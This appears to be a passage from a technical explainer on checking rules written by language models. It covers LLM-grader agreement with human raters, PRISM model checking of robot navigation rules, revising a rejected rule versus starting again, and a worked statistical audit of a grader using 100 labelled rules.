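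Two people scored 99 of the statements using the same method. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.795 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.79 between the grader and each of them, so the grader agreed with each person about as closely as they agreed with each other. The grader, Qwen3.5-27B, was also one of the models playing the games, which could have biased its scores, but its own statements scored among the lowest.

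This result does not carry over to grading a new rule, because nobody has the answer to compare it with. A developer can still hide some established rules from the generator, give it the data behind them, and see how often it finds them. This tests the generator on questions close to the real ones, and the grader's verdicts are trustworthy because it can compare the generator's answers with the hidden rules.

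### What a model checker guarantees

Sampling cases always leaves some untested, but a program called a model checker works through every situation in a mathematical model. A probabilistic model checker also calculates how likely each outcome is. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) used one called PRISM to check rules that control a simulated robot.

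The robot moves on a grid and has to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and slips to one side otherwise. A language model writes an ordered list of rules. One of them allows any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal, hits no wall and cannot slip into the obstacle's path. In each situation, the robot follows the first rule that allows a move.

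The robot must reach each goal with a probability of at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with a probability of at least 0.7. PRISM calculates a lower and an upper bound on each probability, assuming the worst choice among the moves that the list allows. The system accepts the list only if the less favourable bound on each probability meets its threshold.

The guarantee is therefore exact but narrow:

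- It covers one map. The system has to check the same list again for every new map, which takes a median of 2.7 seconds.
- It covers the mathematical model of that map. If a real robot slipped more often than the model assumes, the guarantee would not apply.
- It covers only the requirements that people wrote down, at the thresholds they chose. A list can pass and still hit the obstacle in 30% of runs on the way to each goal.
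- It covers each requirement separately. Three requirements that each hold in 70% of runs might all hold together in as few as 10%.

Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote its lists for small maps, and Arya and colleagues then tested them on maps of up to 20 by 20 squares. PRISM accepted the lists on 91% of maps with randomly placed obstacles and 89% of maps with a regular layout. It accepted none on long games of Pac-Man, and none of the other methods Arya and colleagues tried passed there either. At one of those game lengths, even a perfect player would have met the threshold by only 0.009.

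A low acceptance rate here slows the system down but does not let unsafe rules through. When no list passes, the system writes a new one or postpones the task. A language model grader does not offer this protection, because it accepts some false rules without any sign that it has done so.

#### Revision with accurate reasons

Arya and colleagues also compared revising a rejected rule with starting again, which the RuleForge experiment did not do. When revising, the model received feedback on where runs went wrong, which rule was responsible and how risky each move was. When starting again, it wrote new lists of rules from the original prompt, with the same limit on attempts.

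On random maps, PRISM accepted 91% with revision and 77% with starting again, barely more than the 76% for a single attempt. On maps with a regular layout, it accepted 89% with revision, 75% with starting again and 43% for a single attempt. Revision can clearly work better than starting again when the reasons are correct and specific. This may depend on the task, since Arya and colleagues cite two studies without random events in which starting again worked about as well.

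Verdicts this dependable could also serve as a reward in training, as checks against the correct answers did in Zhou's maths experiment.

### Auditing the grader with 100 labelled rules

Commonsense rules and many general statements have no program or dataset to test them. A developer can still find out how far to trust the grader, by having people label a sample:

1. Decide what counts as correct, including whether exceptions are allowed, and what share of the accepted rules must be correct.
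2. Draw 100 rules at random from everything the generator wrote, before any grading. A sample of accepted rules alone can't show how many correct ones the grader rejects.
3. Have two people label each rule without seeing its grade, and a third settle disagreements.
4. Grade the same rules with the model version, prompt and pass mark that the system will use.
5. Calculate the error rates with their intervals.

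For x successes in n trials, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose people find 60 of the 100 rules correct and 40 false, and the grader accepts 54 of the correct ones and 12 of the false ones.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules accepted | 54 of 60 | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| False rules accepted | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
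| Accepted rules that are correct | 54 of 66 | 82% | 71% to 89% |
| Rejected rules that are false | 28 of 34 | 82% | 66% to 92% |

The grader may filter on its own if the whole interval in the third row lies above the share of accepted rules that the developer needs to be correct. The interval lies between 70% and 90%, so the grader meets a 70% target but not a 90% one. An 80% target falls inside the interval, so the developer needs more labels to decide. High targets require many labels. If 95 of 100 accepted rules are correct, the interval still starts at 89%, and it takes about 133 correct rules out of 140 to raise the lower end above 90%.

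A grader that fails as a filter may still be good enough to rank rules for human review. If the grader here puts the correct rule higher in 1,920 of the 2,400 pairs of one correct and one false rule, its AUROC is 0.80, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.88. This is well above guessing, so reviewers who start with the lowest-graded rules will find false ones faster than those who read in random order. Using the grader to choose between two versions of the same rule requires a separate test on pairs of versions.

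Flagging is the least demanding use of a grader, because the rules it rejects only have to be false more often than rules in general. In the example, probably at least 66% of the rejected rules are false, compared with 40% of the whole sample. GPT-4 would have met this standard in the ULogic test, where nearly all the rules it rejected were invalid. But flagging leaves the accepted rules unchecked. If people reviewed all 34 rejected rules in the example and restored the six correct ones, the collection would still contain 12 false rules alongside 60 correct ones, making it 83% correct.

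The labelled sample also makes it easy to test the remedies from earlier sections: a grader from another model family, questions that ask for faults, a grader that commits to its own answers first, or an average of several grades. Suppose one of these rejects eight of the 12 false rules that got through, but also rejects three more correct ones. Precision would rise from 82% to 93% (51 of 55). If the developer tries several changes and keeps the best, that figure will be too high, so the developer needs a fresh set of labels to measure the chosen change.

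An audit measures one grader on one generator's output. A new prompt or model can change the share of correct rules or the grader's error rates, so either one requires a new audit.
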